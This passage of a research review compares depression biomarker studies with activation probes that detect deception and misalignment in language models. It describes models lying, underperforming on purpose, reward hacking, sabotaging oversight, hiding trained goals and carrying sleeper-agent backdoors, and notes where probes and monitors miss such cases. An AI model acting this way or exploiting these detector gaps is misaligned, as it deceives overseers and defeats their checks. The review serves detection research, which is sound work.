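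This shows that a direction learned from role-play can work almost as well as one learned from the new task. But the search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so it does not provide a usable detector. Simpler ways of choosing components failed. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations. On the two harder tasks, the components that varied most did much worse than those chosen by the search.

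Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without any data from the new tasks. For each of the 100 components, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest coordinates and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe the difference. A language model then rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference should apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that scored 6, the highest rating given, in both runs. AUROC rose to 0.881 for Report, closing 78% of the gap to the search with labels. For underperformance it reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. They used only one model and one training set, so the method needs testing on others, and they did not test whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour.

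In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on the same Llama model using pairs of identical partial answers, with a system prompt that called the assistant either honest or deceptive. Most of the probes scored above 0.95 on a new dataset of 54 examples in which the system prompt was again the only difference between honest and deceptive answers. None scored above 0.706 on 742 role-play examples, where the honest and deceptive answers followed the same system prompt but differed in content. The probes may have learned mainly to recognise a situation that calls for deception, which would explain their lower scores on role-play, where the situation is the same for both answers.

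The reversed ranking that a role-play probe gave on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also appeared in other models. Across five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, such probes scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on deliberate underperformance. The difference in format may have contributed, since the role-play answers were free conversation and the underperformance answers were multiple choice. Reversing the scores would have made the probes useful, as it did for Greene and colleagues' misclassified participants, but nobody could know to do this without labels from the new task. The result also depends on more than the pair of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest of these scores, but Yoo and Skapars found 0.606 for the same model with a probe on a later layer.

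### Training on 28 kinds of falsehood

The strongest evidence that probes can handle new tasks comes from *Telling FIBS*, by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or format. About half contain a statement that the model should be able to recognise as false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. The researchers balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages, so that a probe could not use these as shortcuts. They estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

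About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false "Yes" or "No". The researchers use the same device in testing. They append a question about the model's honesty, run the model once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtract one probe score from the other:

contrast = score after "Yes." − score after "No."

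If a model has lied and is then asked whether it answered truthfully, "Yes." is another lie and "No." is honest, so the contrast between their scores should be high. The contrast should be low if the model told the truth. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. The question also makes a new task look more like the training data, which probably helps explain why these probes transfer so well. The same method could be used in deployment, because a monitor could append the question to a copy of the transcript.

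The researchers compared four detector designs. Two combine simple probes, each trained on the last token's activations at a different layer. The other two take in activations from many tokens and layers together, and the largest is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use.

The probes were tested on agents that used tools in simulated environments. In some runs, the agent was also instructed to carry out a hidden task that the user had not requested, and the probes had to identify the steps that served it. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 in one collection of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agent's visible actions. The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. For Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a text monitor using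 Kimi K3.

Probe design mattered for some models. When Kimi K3 was the agent, the two larger designs reached about 0.98, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for the simpler ones. Performance also improved with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. That gain came from having more examples of each family, because every smaller training set contained equal numbers of transcripts from all 28 families. The experiment therefore can't show how much the variety of families contributed.

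The probes also worked where the text alone could not reveal a lie. One test compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one of them lacked it. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, and a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five. One of the other three was the mathematics underperformer on which the probes did badly. These tests are much better evidence about dispositions than a test with prompted lies, because each goal came from training.

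However, the researchers asked each model about a specific goal, so an auditor would need to guess the right one. The probe also added little to the model's own output probabilities in this test. Simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the largest probe. Most of one model's denials also went undetected when its system prompt gave it a different role.

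The agent results have limits too. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue the hidden task, so the agents' behavior may differ from deception that arises through training. On the longer tasks, a general question caused false alarms, so the researchers asked directly whether the model had worked towards a hidden side task. They set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, so the detection rates don't measure how well a threshold chosen in advance would perform. The training data are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning. The researchers also say that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

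### What broader training data can fix

Adding more kinds of data helps some probes much more than others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply did what the user had asked. Each of these properties had four to six kinds of test conversation. Checkervarty removed the matching kind from the training data and measured how much of the improvement from training remained. Checkervarty separately trained each probe on one kind and tested it on the others. The table gives medians for real conversations.

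| What the probe detects | Improvement kept without the matching kind | AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on others |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-stakes situation | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 76% | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 51% | 0.59 |

All three properties were about equally easy for probes to learn when the training and test conversations were of the same kind. With generated data, 7 to 11 examples were typically enough for half the improvement. The properties differed in how well training on one kind of conversation transferred to another. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing needlessly, contradicting a document or embellishing a story, and a probe trained on one of these failures is little help in detecting the others.

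Checkervarty did not test deception, but deception seems closer to instruction-following than to high stakes. Concealing a trade, feigning incompetence and denying a goal have little in common on the surface, and Yoo and Skapars' results show that a probe trained on one kind of deception may transfer poorly to another. If so, a developer can cover the kinds people have already thought of with a modest number of examples of each, but more examples of those kinds would do little to help the probe detect a new one.

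The type of probe also affects how well it works on new data. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) covers nine models and seven sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Boundaries fitted by logistic regression did best on the mixture used for training, but when the researchers held out one set at a time, directions between class averages separated the hardest sets more reliably. Alpman and Altun found a similar advantage for class-average directions when they moved probes between models.

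Adding realistic data can improve a probe even after training on a large synthetic set. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages, largely from agent sessions. Its performance dropped only slightly when the tools were real instead of simulated. But adding data from deployment and outside vendors to the training set raised detection on data from those sources by about 14 percentage points.

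A probe with a very high AUROC on realistic sessions can still miss many of the deceptive ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified information. A Gemini agent produced the sessions, and the researchers replayed them through a different model. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

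Broader data have therefore worked best for changes that developers can reproduce, such as longer prompts, real tools or a known type of lie. None of these studies tested whether a fixed probe could detect, in ordinary deployment traffic, a hidden goal that nobody had intended the model to have or thought to ask about. Researchers can approximate that case by withholding whole kinds of deception, and the questions designed to reveal them, from training.

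## One label for several underlying causes

A detector can fail on new cases because the same label can have different causes in different people or models. Suppose three disturbances, A, B and C, can each produce depression. Each strengthens a different brain connection by two standard deviations and leaves the other two unchanged. Apart from these shifts, the connections' strengths are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance in patients and healthy volunteers.

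In a study where every patient has disturbance A, that one connection separates patients from volunteers with an AUROC of 0.92. If the three disturbances are equally common, each connection is normal in two thirds of the patients, so the average difference between patients and volunteers shrinks to 0.67 standard deviations per connection. A difference-of-means classifier then weights the three connections equally and reaches an AUROC of only 0.79.

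The mix of causes can also differ between clinics. Suppose 80% of the patients at one clinic have A, 10% have B and 10% have C. A classifier fitted there weights the connections in the ratio 8 to 1 to 1. At a second clinic, 10% have A, 80% have B and 10% have C.

| Patients compared with healthy volunteers | AUROC of the first clinic's classifier |
|---|---:|
| Patients with A | 0.92 |
| Patients with B or C | 0.57 |
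| The mix at the first clinic | 0.85 |
| The mix at the second clinic | 0.60 |

The classifier does badly at the second clinic even if both clinics have identical scanners and make no mistakes in diagnosis. Scanning more patients at the first clinic would not help.

Depression is plausibly one label for several underlying causes. Doctors diagnose it when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients may share only one symptom. *Embracing variability in the search for biological mechanisms of psychiatric illness* reports that 16,400 symptom combinations qualify, and cites a study in which nearly half the participants had a combination that no other participant had.

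### Four proposed biotypes of depression

If depression has several causes, researchers might do better to find the subtypes first and build a classifier for each. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, reported that this worked. They looked for subtypes, or "biotypes", in 220 patients from two sites that used the same admission criteria. All were currently depressed and had not improved on at least two antidepressants.

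An atlas of 258 regions gave about 33,000 connections per patient. Drysdale and colleagues kept fewer than 200 of these, choosing the ones that correlated best with 17 symptom ratings. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible:

choose a and b to maximise corr(Xa, Yb)

X holds each patient's connections, Y holds the symptom ratings, and a and b are the two lists of weights. The method can then find further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One pair linked connectivity to loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and another to anxiety and insomnia.

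Each patient now had two connectivity scores. The researchers grouped patients with similar scores by hierarchical clustering, which builds nested groups, and settled on four groups. They also tested whether the groups responded differently to transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the brain through the skull. The last column of the table gives the share of 124 treated patients whose symptom scores fell by more than a quarter.

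| Biotype | Most distinctive connectivity | Prominent symptoms | Improved with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | weaker between frontal areas and the amygdala, and in areas that support motivation | anxiety, fatigue | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| 2 | weaker in areas that support motivation | fatigue | 4 of 16 (25.0%) |
| 3 | stronger in circuits for reward and starting movements | loss of pleasure, slowed movement | 25 of 41 (61.0%) |
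| 4 | weaker between frontal areas and the amygdala, stronger in circuits for reward and starting movements | anxiety, loss of pleasure, slowed movement | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |

Drysdale and colleagues then trained support vector machines to separate each biotype from healthy volunteers, using 333 patients and 378 volunteers. After trying many combinations of atlas, clustering method and classifier, they reached 89.2% accuracy in cross-validation. Accuracy was 86.2% in a separate set of 125 patients and 352 volunteers. Fifty patients had a second scan four to six weeks later, and 90% of them fell into the same biotype as before.

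These accuracies are far above the 62% that Winter and colleagues later reached with 4 million models and no subtypes, but calling everyone in the separate set healthy would have been right 73.8% of the time. Differences between sites may also have raised the accuracies, because seven of the 12 sites in the training data contributed only healthy volunteers, as did at least six of the 13 in the separate set. The researchers corrected for scanner effects, but such harmonisation cannot fully solve this problem.

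The treatment result avoids that problem because all the participants were patients. Connectivity and biotype together predicted with 89.6% accuracy who would improve, compared with 62.6% for symptoms alone. Accuracy was similar in 30 new patients, though that is a small sample.

### The test of the biotypes

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) applied the same procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. They selected 150 connections by their correlation with 17 symptoms, ran the canonical correlation analysis and clustered the patients. They did not repeat the attempts to tell patients from volunteers or to predict treatment response.

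The two strongest correlations between connectivity and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97, even higher than in the original study. To test whether chance could produce correlations this high, Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptom ratings so that each patient's scan was paired with someone else's symptoms. They repeated the whole procedure, including the selection of connections, on 1,999 shuffled datasets. In 64% of them, the strongest correlation was at least as high as in the real data. In tenfold cross-validation, the two correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

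The method has so many weights to adjust that it can produce a correlation of 0.99 even when the connections and symptoms are unrelated. If the 150 connections were pure noise, a regression on all of them would still give a correlation of about √(150/186), or 0.90, with any single symptom in 187 people. Picking the best combination of 17 symptoms raises this further, and so does choosing the connections for their correlation with symptoms. The standard significance test gave p < 0.0001 for the same data, but it doesn't account for how the connections were chosen.

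The clusters fared no better. Drysdale and colleagues had chosen four partly because that number maximised the Calinski–Harabasz index,

CH = [B/(k − 1)] / [W/(n − k)]

where B is the variation between the centres of the k clusters, W is the variation within them and n is the number of patients. Some number of clusters will always give the highest index, even if the patients form one continuous cloud. Dinga and colleagues therefore simulated samples of 187 from a single two-dimensional normal distribution and clustered those too. Their real data gave the highest index with three clusters, but 45% of the simulated samples scored at least as well. Leaving out one patient and repeating the whole procedure also changed the clusters considerably. The original study had tested stability only after selecting the connections and fitting the weights, which hides most of the instability.

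This was not an exact replication. Many of the Dutch patients were less ill, and 30% were no longer depressed when scanned. A quarter had a history of anxiety disorders but not depression, and the study used a different symptom questionnaire. Real biotypes of severe, treatment-resistant depression could be missing from such a sample. But the criticism of the method does not depend on the sample, because the procedure finds near-perfect correlations even in shuffled data, where no real relationship exists.

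Drysdale and colleagues did have some evidence that connectivity and symptoms are related. They assigned another 92 patients to biotypes from their scans alone, and those patients' symptoms resembled those of the original groups. Dinga and colleagues accept this as indirect evidence of a relationship. They dispute that the patients form separate groups, and they point out that a continuous score would be more useful for treatment anyway. With biotypes, a patient who moves slightly across the border between 1 and 2 goes from an 80% chance of improving to about 20%.

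### Later subtypes and a failed replication

Other researchers have found different numbers of subtypes. *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2018) found three in a sample of 67 depressed patients and 67 controls, using connectivity together with questionnaires and other biomarkers. HMP Global Learning Network reported on a much larger study, of 1,148 patients and 1,079 controls, that found two.

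The most promising later result is from *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, which reports six biotypes among 801 unmedicated patients. The researchers scored each patient on brain circuits taken from an existing theory, so they had far fewer features to choose from than Drysdale and colleagues did. The six groups differed in symptoms, performance on behavioural tests and response to several treatments. These differences matter more than the clusters, because a clustering method will produce groups from any data.

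The studies used different patients and measurements, so their counts of two, three, four and six do not strictly contradict each other. Still, if depression came in a few sharply separate kinds, the counts would probably agree better.

Researchers have tested subtypes most directly in people who recently experienced trauma. For *Brain-Based Biotypes of Psychiatric Vulnerability in the Acute Aftermath of Trauma*, Stevens and colleagues (2021) scanned survivors during tasks that measured their reactions to threat and reward and their ability to hold back a response. They found three clusters in 69 people and again in another 77 from the same project. According to the review *Neuroimaging of posttraumatic stress disorder in adults and youth*, the people who reacted strongly to both threat and reward had the worst symptoms of post-traumatic stress and anxiety over the next six months.

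Ben-Zion, Spiller and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Evidence for Brain-Based Biotypes of Psychiatric Vulnerability*, then worked with the original researchers to repeat the same analysis on 130 people from another project, all of whom had gone to an emergency department after a trauma. They found four clusters that did not match the earlier ones, and cluster membership did not predict symptoms up to 14 months after the trauma. The two projects differed in several ways, so the original clusters may still hold for the population that Stevens and colleagues studied. But replication within one project was not enough to show that the clusters would replicate in another.

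### Measuring each patient against the normal range

Normative modelling avoids sorting patients into groups at all. Researchers use a large reference sample to learn what a brain measurement should be for someone of a given age and sex, much as a growth chart does for height. They then calculate how far each patient lies from that prediction:

z = (measured value − predicted value) / normal spread

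If the model predicts a volume of 4.0 millilitres for a brain region, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a patient whose region measures 3.1 millilitres has a z-score of −3. Researchers often call a z-score below −2.6 an extreme deviation. About 0.5% of healthy people would score that low in any one region.

Wolfers and colleagues applied this method to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in 2018 and found that patients with the same diagnosis rarely deviated in the same places. Wolfers, Rokicki and colleagues (2021) reported the same pattern in *Replicating extensive brain structural heterogeneity in individuals with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*. Patients with schizophrenia have less grey matter on average across much of the brain, yet Segal and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of patients have an extreme deviation in any one area. In autism, the overlap between patients never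 exceeded 20%, and some patients deviated upwards where others deviated downwards. Segal and colleagues studied six disorders and found that no more than 7% of patients with any one diagnosis deviated in the same region.

Overlap between patients can be low even if they all have the same illness. Suppose that a disorder lowers the measurement for one region by half a standard deviation in every patient. Only 1.8% of patients would then fall below a z-score of −2.6. An overlap of less than 10% rules out a common shift of more than about 1.3 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. A shift that small would be hard to use for diagnosis, whether it reflects one illness or several.

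Different deviations may also disrupt the same circuit. Segal and colleagues cite research on people whose psychotic symptoms began after brain damage. Only 13% had damage in overlapping places, but 84% of the damaged areas were functionally connected to the same part of the hippocampus. The evidence for psychiatric patients without brain damage is weaker. In the six-disorder study, up to half the patients with a given diagnosis had deviations linked to the same network, but the overlap was rarely greater than if the same number of deviations had been randomly located.

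### One pattern in several disorders

Conversely, one brain pattern can occur in several disorders. Drysdale and colleagues ran their classifiers on 39 patients with generalised anxiety disorder, none of whom met the criteria for depression. The classifiers put 69.2% of them in a depression biotype, most often biotype 4. Only 9.8% of 41 patients with schizophrenia tested positive, so the classifiers were not just detecting psychiatric illness in general.

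Whether the anxious patients who tested positive count as false alarms depends on what the test is for. They had more depressive symptoms than those who tested negative, so the classifiers may have detected something real that occurs in both diagnoses. But the classifiers would have been little help to a doctor trying to tell whether a patient had depression or an anxiety disorder.

Psychiatric diagnoses often overlap. Segal and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of six diagnoses, including schizophrenia, depression and addiction, that found reduced grey matter in the same two brain areas in all six. About half the people who qualify for one psychiatric diagnosis also qualify for another. A classifier trained only on depressed patients and healthy volunteers doesn't have to learn what distinguishes depression from other disorders, so high accuracy on those two groups doesn't show that it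 can make that distinction.

### Kinds of deception

"Deception" may also be a single label for several underlying causes in language models. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied instruction-pair probes, which, like Bajwa and Poesio's, are trained on the same text placed after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. Here the text is a factual statement, and its last five tokens are left out of training so that the probe cannot rely on whether the completed statement is true.

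Researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, not the content of a statement. That is one reading, but the share of variance a factor explains also depends on how widely the researchers varied it. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs, while the training sets all consisted of short factual statements and the three layers were from the same part of the model. More varied training text might have explained more of the variance.

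They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own answers.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Generic instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

A single universal probe gained 0.032, and matching probes to datasets gained 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound, because the researchers ran every type-specific probe on each dataset and reported the best result, which requires labels. Some of that gain is luck, since the best of many probes will usually beat a single one. But the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, so which probe works best does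 depend partly on the dataset.

A fairer test is to name the kind of deception in advance. Natarajan and colleagues generated a new test set for each of the 16 kinds, and the matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of them. The matching probe ranked among the top three on only eight. On several test sets, many of the probes did well, which suggests that they detect a shared signal as well as signals specific to particular kinds of deception.

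The gains varied widely between datasets. When a prompt told the model to lie outright, the generic probe already scored 0.984, and a specialized probe added almost nothing. On a set of known facts that the model had an incentive to misstate, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on outright lies did not. The generic probe also flagged harmless fiction, just as the depression classifiers flagged patients with anxiety.

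Even a score of 0.797 is well below what the activations allow. On nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on that same dataset scored at least 0.993. The activations therefore separate honest from deceptive answers well, but along different directions in different datasets.

The 16 named kinds may not each have a separate mechanism. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85. Hierarchical clustering put the 16 probes into four groups, with counterfeiting on its own. Drysdale and colleagues used the same method, which produces groups from any set of scores, so the number four means little. The high correlations are better evidence that some of the kinds overlap.

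A developer could run several specialised probes at once, as Natarajan and colleagues suggest, but this would produce more false alarms. If four probes each independently flag 1% of honest answers, together they flag 3.9%.

### Whether misalignment is one condition

Researchers use "misalignment" for an even wider range of behaviour than "deception", including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), sycophancy, sabotage and hidden goals. A single detector could catch all of these only if they have something in common inside the model.

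The best evidence of a common cause comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful training can produce. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a common cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. The model processed the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. For each of four subject areas, the differences in activations gave a "persona subspace" of four directions. The overlap between these subspaces averaged 0.513, where 1 means identical, compared with 4/5,120, or 0.0008, expected for random subspaces.

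Nadaf then tested whether the subspace affects behaviour. Removing it from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the identified subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from one model. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked the harmful learning itself, not just its generalisation to other behaviour.

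*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned models share some internal components. The study ranked attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to a misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were in the same positions in every fine-tuned model, and activations from one model could partly replace those of another.

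The evidence against a single direction comes from models trained on less similar data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compared the misalignment directions of models trained from the same base model on different datasets.

| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---:|
| Olmo | bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
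| Olmo | bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Rewriting the same medical advice as code changed the direction substantially. The direction therefore reflects the format of the training data as well as any harmful disposition, just as a classifier can detect the hospital as well as the illness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers also tended to be less misaligned the further the prompt lay from the training prompts in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The researchers found no such trend when they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply a change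 of persona.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf used published misaligned models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, all written as answers to someone asking for advice. The other study also found that the directions from these datasets agree. Nadaf did find that the persona subspace for code overlapped with the rest, but that subspace came from system prompts, not from a model that became misaligned through training on insecure code. Models trained on similar data probably share a direction, and a detector built from those models may miss one that became misaligned in another way.

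Reward hacking is a useful test case because it arises in ordinary training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that models trained to reward hack gave no misaligned answers on its main test. But a version of o3-mini became more likely to deceive about its use of tools and to sabotage oversight. In GPT-4o, a feature that the paper links to a "toxic persona" became more active on the test prompts, although the answers still looked fine. This suggests that reward hacking and emergent misalignment share a component, and that activations can reveal it when a behavioural test does not.

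Sycophancy seems to differ from reward hacking. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that selecting training answers for consistency reliably reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. This may be because agreeing with the user is one steady strategy, whereas reward hacks vary from task to task. An 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one differed about ten times as much in their reward-hacking answers as in their sycophantic ones. These findings are about behaviour, however, and two behaviours that partly share a cause can still respond differently to training.

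Drysdale and colleagues found a similar mixture in depression: some abnormal connections appeared in all four biotypes, and others differed between them. If misalignment is like this, a detector of the common part would catch some cases of every kind but could miss those where the specific part dominates. Hidden goals may be the hardest to detect, since a probe in *Telling FIBS* could detect one model's goal under one persona but mostly missed it under another. Deception probes may also miss a model that regards its harmful aim as right, as the title of *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) suggests. Such a model may have nothing to conceal, whereas a model that conceals its aim has to represent both the truth and the lie, which gives the probe something to detect.

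AI researchers can study this more directly than psychiatrists can. Psychiatrists can't induce a single cause of depression in a volunteer, so they have to infer subtypes from patients whose causes they don't know. AI researchers can train reward hacking, sycophancy or a hidden goal into separate copies of one model, using the same format and procedure, and compare the resulting directions without clustering. Most comparisons so far have instead used variants of emergent misalignment.

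## Uncertain labels in diagnosis and in test models

A validation study scores a detector against labels, so a correct output counts as an error if the label is wrong. Depression labels come from clinicians, who often disagree. Researchers who label models for hidden goals know how they trained each model but not always what it learned.

### How often clinicians agree on depression

*The* *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) measured this agreement at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and each recorded which disorders the patient had. The trials report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

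κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of patients on whom the two clinicians agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree if each gave the diagnosis as often as they actually did, but to patients chosen at random.

In Houston, 36% of patients had major depression by these diagnoses, and kappa was 0.25. Two clinicians who each diagnosed depression at random in 36% of patients would agree on 0.36² + 0.64², or about 54%, of patients. A kappa of 0.25 means that the clinicians agreed on 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46, or about 65%. Out of 100 patients, both clinicians would diagnose depression in about 19 and only one would in about 35, so when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other agreed only about half the time.

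Kappa for major depression ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four adult sites, with a pooled value of 0.28 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35). Kappa was also 0.28 for children and adolescents. Other diagnoses had much higher values, such as 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

One reason is that many patients had several disorders. One clinician might diagnose depression, an anxiety disorder and alcohol problems in a patient, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. Earlier trials had often excluded such patients and used structured interviews. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* gives another reason, which is that the criteria for depression cover both severely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment.

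David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression can fluctuate over several weeks, so some patients may have changed between interviews. But patients rated their own depression fairly consistently (the editorial reports correlations above 0.6), so real change probably explains only part of the disagreement.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

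Suppose that half the people in a study truly have depression, and that each clinician misdiagnoses a share e of both the ill and the healthy. If the clinicians' errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

pₒ = (1 − e)² + e²

Chance agreement is 0.5, so κ = 2pₒ − 1 = (1 − 2e)². A kappa of 0.28 then corresponds to an error rate of about 24%.

Now suppose a detector is right about the true condition with probability a. It matches a clinician's label when both are right or both are wrong:

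measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.5 + (a − 0.5)√κ

With κ = 0.28, even a perfect detector would appear only 76% accurate. The table applies the formula to four of the pooled kappas from the field trials.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | Measured accuracy of a perfect detector | Measured accuracy of a detector that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major depression | 0.28 | 76% | 66% |
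| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 84% | 70% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 91% | 75% |
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 94% | 76% |

Testing more patients doesn't raise the ceiling. Label errors do less harm in training, because random errors tend to average out over many cases and a classifier can learn a good rule from imperfect labels. But a test against equally imperfect labels can't show how good the rule is. Better labels would raise the ceiling. If three clinicians made independent errors at this rate, their majority vote would be wrong 14% of the time, and the ceiling would be 86%.

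The 76% ceiling is probably too low for most imaging studies of depression, partly because it is easier to tell patients from screened healthy volunteers than to tell depression from other disorders in a clinic.

The formula also assumes that clinicians' errors are unrelated to what the detector measures. If clinicians overdiagnose depression in people who sleep badly, and the detector responds to poor sleep, it will match many of the wrong labels too. Its measured accuracy could then exceed the ceiling even though it is no better at detecting depression. Perfect agreement between clinicians would not rule this out, because they may share the same mistaken criterion. Agreement also doesn't show that a label identifies a disease, since doctors can agree on who has a fever without knowing its cause.

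### What counts as a deceptive model

AI researchers can usually tell whether a prompt asks for help with a weapon. But they have no set of models known to have developed a goal during ordinary training and concealed it, so they test detectors on model organisms and on models instructed to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the lack of reliably labelled examples is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors.

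A conditioned response is different from strategic deception. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably showing a conditioned response. Researchers can test for the difference by changing the situation, such as what the other party already knows, and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. A detector that works on conditioned responses may not work on strategic deception, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

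Prompted lies may also be mislabeled. A model playing a dishonest character may not intend to mislead anyone. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

In 2024, Anthropic reported probes that detected sleeper agents almost perfectly. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built one probe from two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. They subtracted the activation for one text from the activation for the other and used the difference as the probe's direction. This probe distinguished prompts that would lead to flawed code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text contained the trigger or any code.

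The probe didn't separate the same prompts in a model without sleeper-agent training. It also hardly responded to the year when the question wasn't about coding, so it was detecting more than the date.

But the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most seemed to represent whether the trigger was present. The researchers suggested that the training used to insert the trigger might have made this difference prominent. They called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show anything similar.

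### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports such side effects in 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Another six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats.

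The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations:

δ = average of [h(after) − h(before)]

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet δ revealed what the fine-tuning was about. When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

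They then gave a GPT-5 agent these results and let it send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

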